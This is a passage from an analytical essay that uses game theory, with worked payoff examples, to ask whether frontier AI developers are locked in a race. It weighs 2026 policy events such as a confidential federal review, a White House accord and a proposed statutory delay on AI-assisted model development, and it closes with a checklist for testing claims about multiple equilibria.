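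Suppose p1 is 0.6, p2 is 0.1, and a developer that holds back alone loses another 2. Going fast still loses 3 against a slow rival, but it gains 4 instead of 2 against a fast one. Going fast then becomes risk-dominant, even though the fines haven't changed. Customers may instead reward holding back, since Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the refusal.

### A review that outsiders cannot see

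An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced AI systems, but the administration kept the details confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

The review may improve observability by raising the government's detection rate, but a higher rate alone can't remove the fast equilibrium if the government is unwilling to act on what it finds. Because the process is secret, developers also can't use it to find out whether their rivals are being careful. If the companies knew the terms of the review and who had taken part, it might give each of them more reason to expect restraint from the others.

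The government may have wanted early access to the models, with no intention of slowing anyone down. Such access is valuable to any government that wants to use advanced AI itself or prepare for its misuse, and a voluntary scheme is an easy way to get it. In that case, the review would look the same whether the market had one equilibrium or two.

### Calls to slow down together

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request concerns observability and commitment, because companies can't rely on a common pace unless they can check that others are keeping to it. But employees would have the same reason to ask for these tools if the competition were a prisoner's dilemma.

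Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay in September. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. If their support is sincere, it fits both the assumption of complements and a prisoner's dilemma, since developers would welcome a joint slowdown in either game. Their replies don't show which game they are in, because the games differ in what a developer does once its rival has actually slowed down.

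Karpf is suspicious of Anthropic's motives. He points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A leader may want a slower race because it would finish first. Rules can also protect every established company from newcomers. A rule that costs each company 1 to follow would take a tenth of what a slow developer earns in the running example, but all the profit of a newcomer that expected to earn 1.

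Protecting all the large companies would explain why Altman and Musk agreed, while protecting Anthropic's lead would not, since their companies would be giving up a chance to overtake Anthropic. But a rule that shuts out newcomers can also end a race among the companies that remain, so evidence of self-interest doesn't show that the companies are wrong about the race.

### A pact without penalties

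The White House accord followed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it is one page long and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Gan describes its four layers: each company sets up internal controls on its models, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards.

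The accord is a very weak test of commitment, because a company that breaks it loses nothing except perhaps its reputation. It does more for observability, since outside auditors will see what happens inside each company. But it doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results, so rivals and the public may not learn of them. The regular meetings could matter more than the audits if they changed what the companies expect of one another. Gan notes that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns.

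If the companies don't slow down after the accord, that will be little evidence against a slow equilibrium, because slowing down was not part of the accord. A public ceremony attended by the main competitors otherwise looks like an ideal chance to move an industry from one equilibrium to another.

Public relations is a simpler explanation. Basu describes the accord's terms as "project optimism" and "police yourselves", and says it followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

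### The November proposal and the charge of capture

In November, Amodei proposed turning part of this into law. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the technology-industry newsletter *AI*, calls this a speed limit on AI building AI and reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

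This is the year's most direct evidence on commitment. If Anthropic keeps to its own limit, it puts itself at a disadvantage before its rivals have agreed to anything, which is more than any of the statements required. A company in a plain dilemma would accept no delay unless it also valued the safety or the publicity. The gap between 14 days alone and 60 to 90 days under a common law is what one would expect of a company that can tolerate a short delay by itself and a longer one if its rivals are bound too. Rivals would still need a way to check which model Anthropic's researchers were using.

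Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to the Axios story *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be shaping the rules for its own benefit. If a leading company wrote the rules, a government might be slow to punish that company even when it was the only fast one, and p1 would fall.

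The simple models don't explain why developers would respond coldly to a rule that keeps them both slow. In both the dilemma and the game with two equilibria, both developers gain from such a rule, so both should want it. Developers that don't want it may doubt that the government would enforce it, expect to win the race, or fear foreign competitors that an American law wouldn't bind. The running example leaves out all three factors. Its two developers are identical and have no foreign rivals.

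A better test may come in 2027. Parekh notes that the Democratic Party takes control of both houses of Congress in January. If Congress passed a common speed limit and later let it lapse, companies in a dilemma would quickly return to racing. With two equilibria, they could stay slow as long as each still expected to be punished for going fast alone.

### A checklist for judging the claim

A reader who meets the claim that AI competition has several equilibria can ask these questions:

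1. What does a developer gain by going fast when its rivals are slow, and when they are fast? The claim needs the first figure to be negative and the second to be positive.
2. What makes the second figure higher? Weak enforcement, shared danger and customers who leave for a faster rival call for different remedies.
3. How does anyone know that a developer would be punished for going fast alone? If nobody has tried it, the evidence has to come from smaller companies or other industries.
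4. Has an event that affected only one developer changed the pace of the others?
5. Did the industry keep its new pace after the original cause had gone, and could long contracts or new data centres explain that?
6. Could one equilibrium have moved instead, for example because of new chips, another competitor or a larger prize?
7. Does the evidence consist of statements, or did a company give up money or time?
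8. Does the result still hold with the actual number of developers, or only with two?
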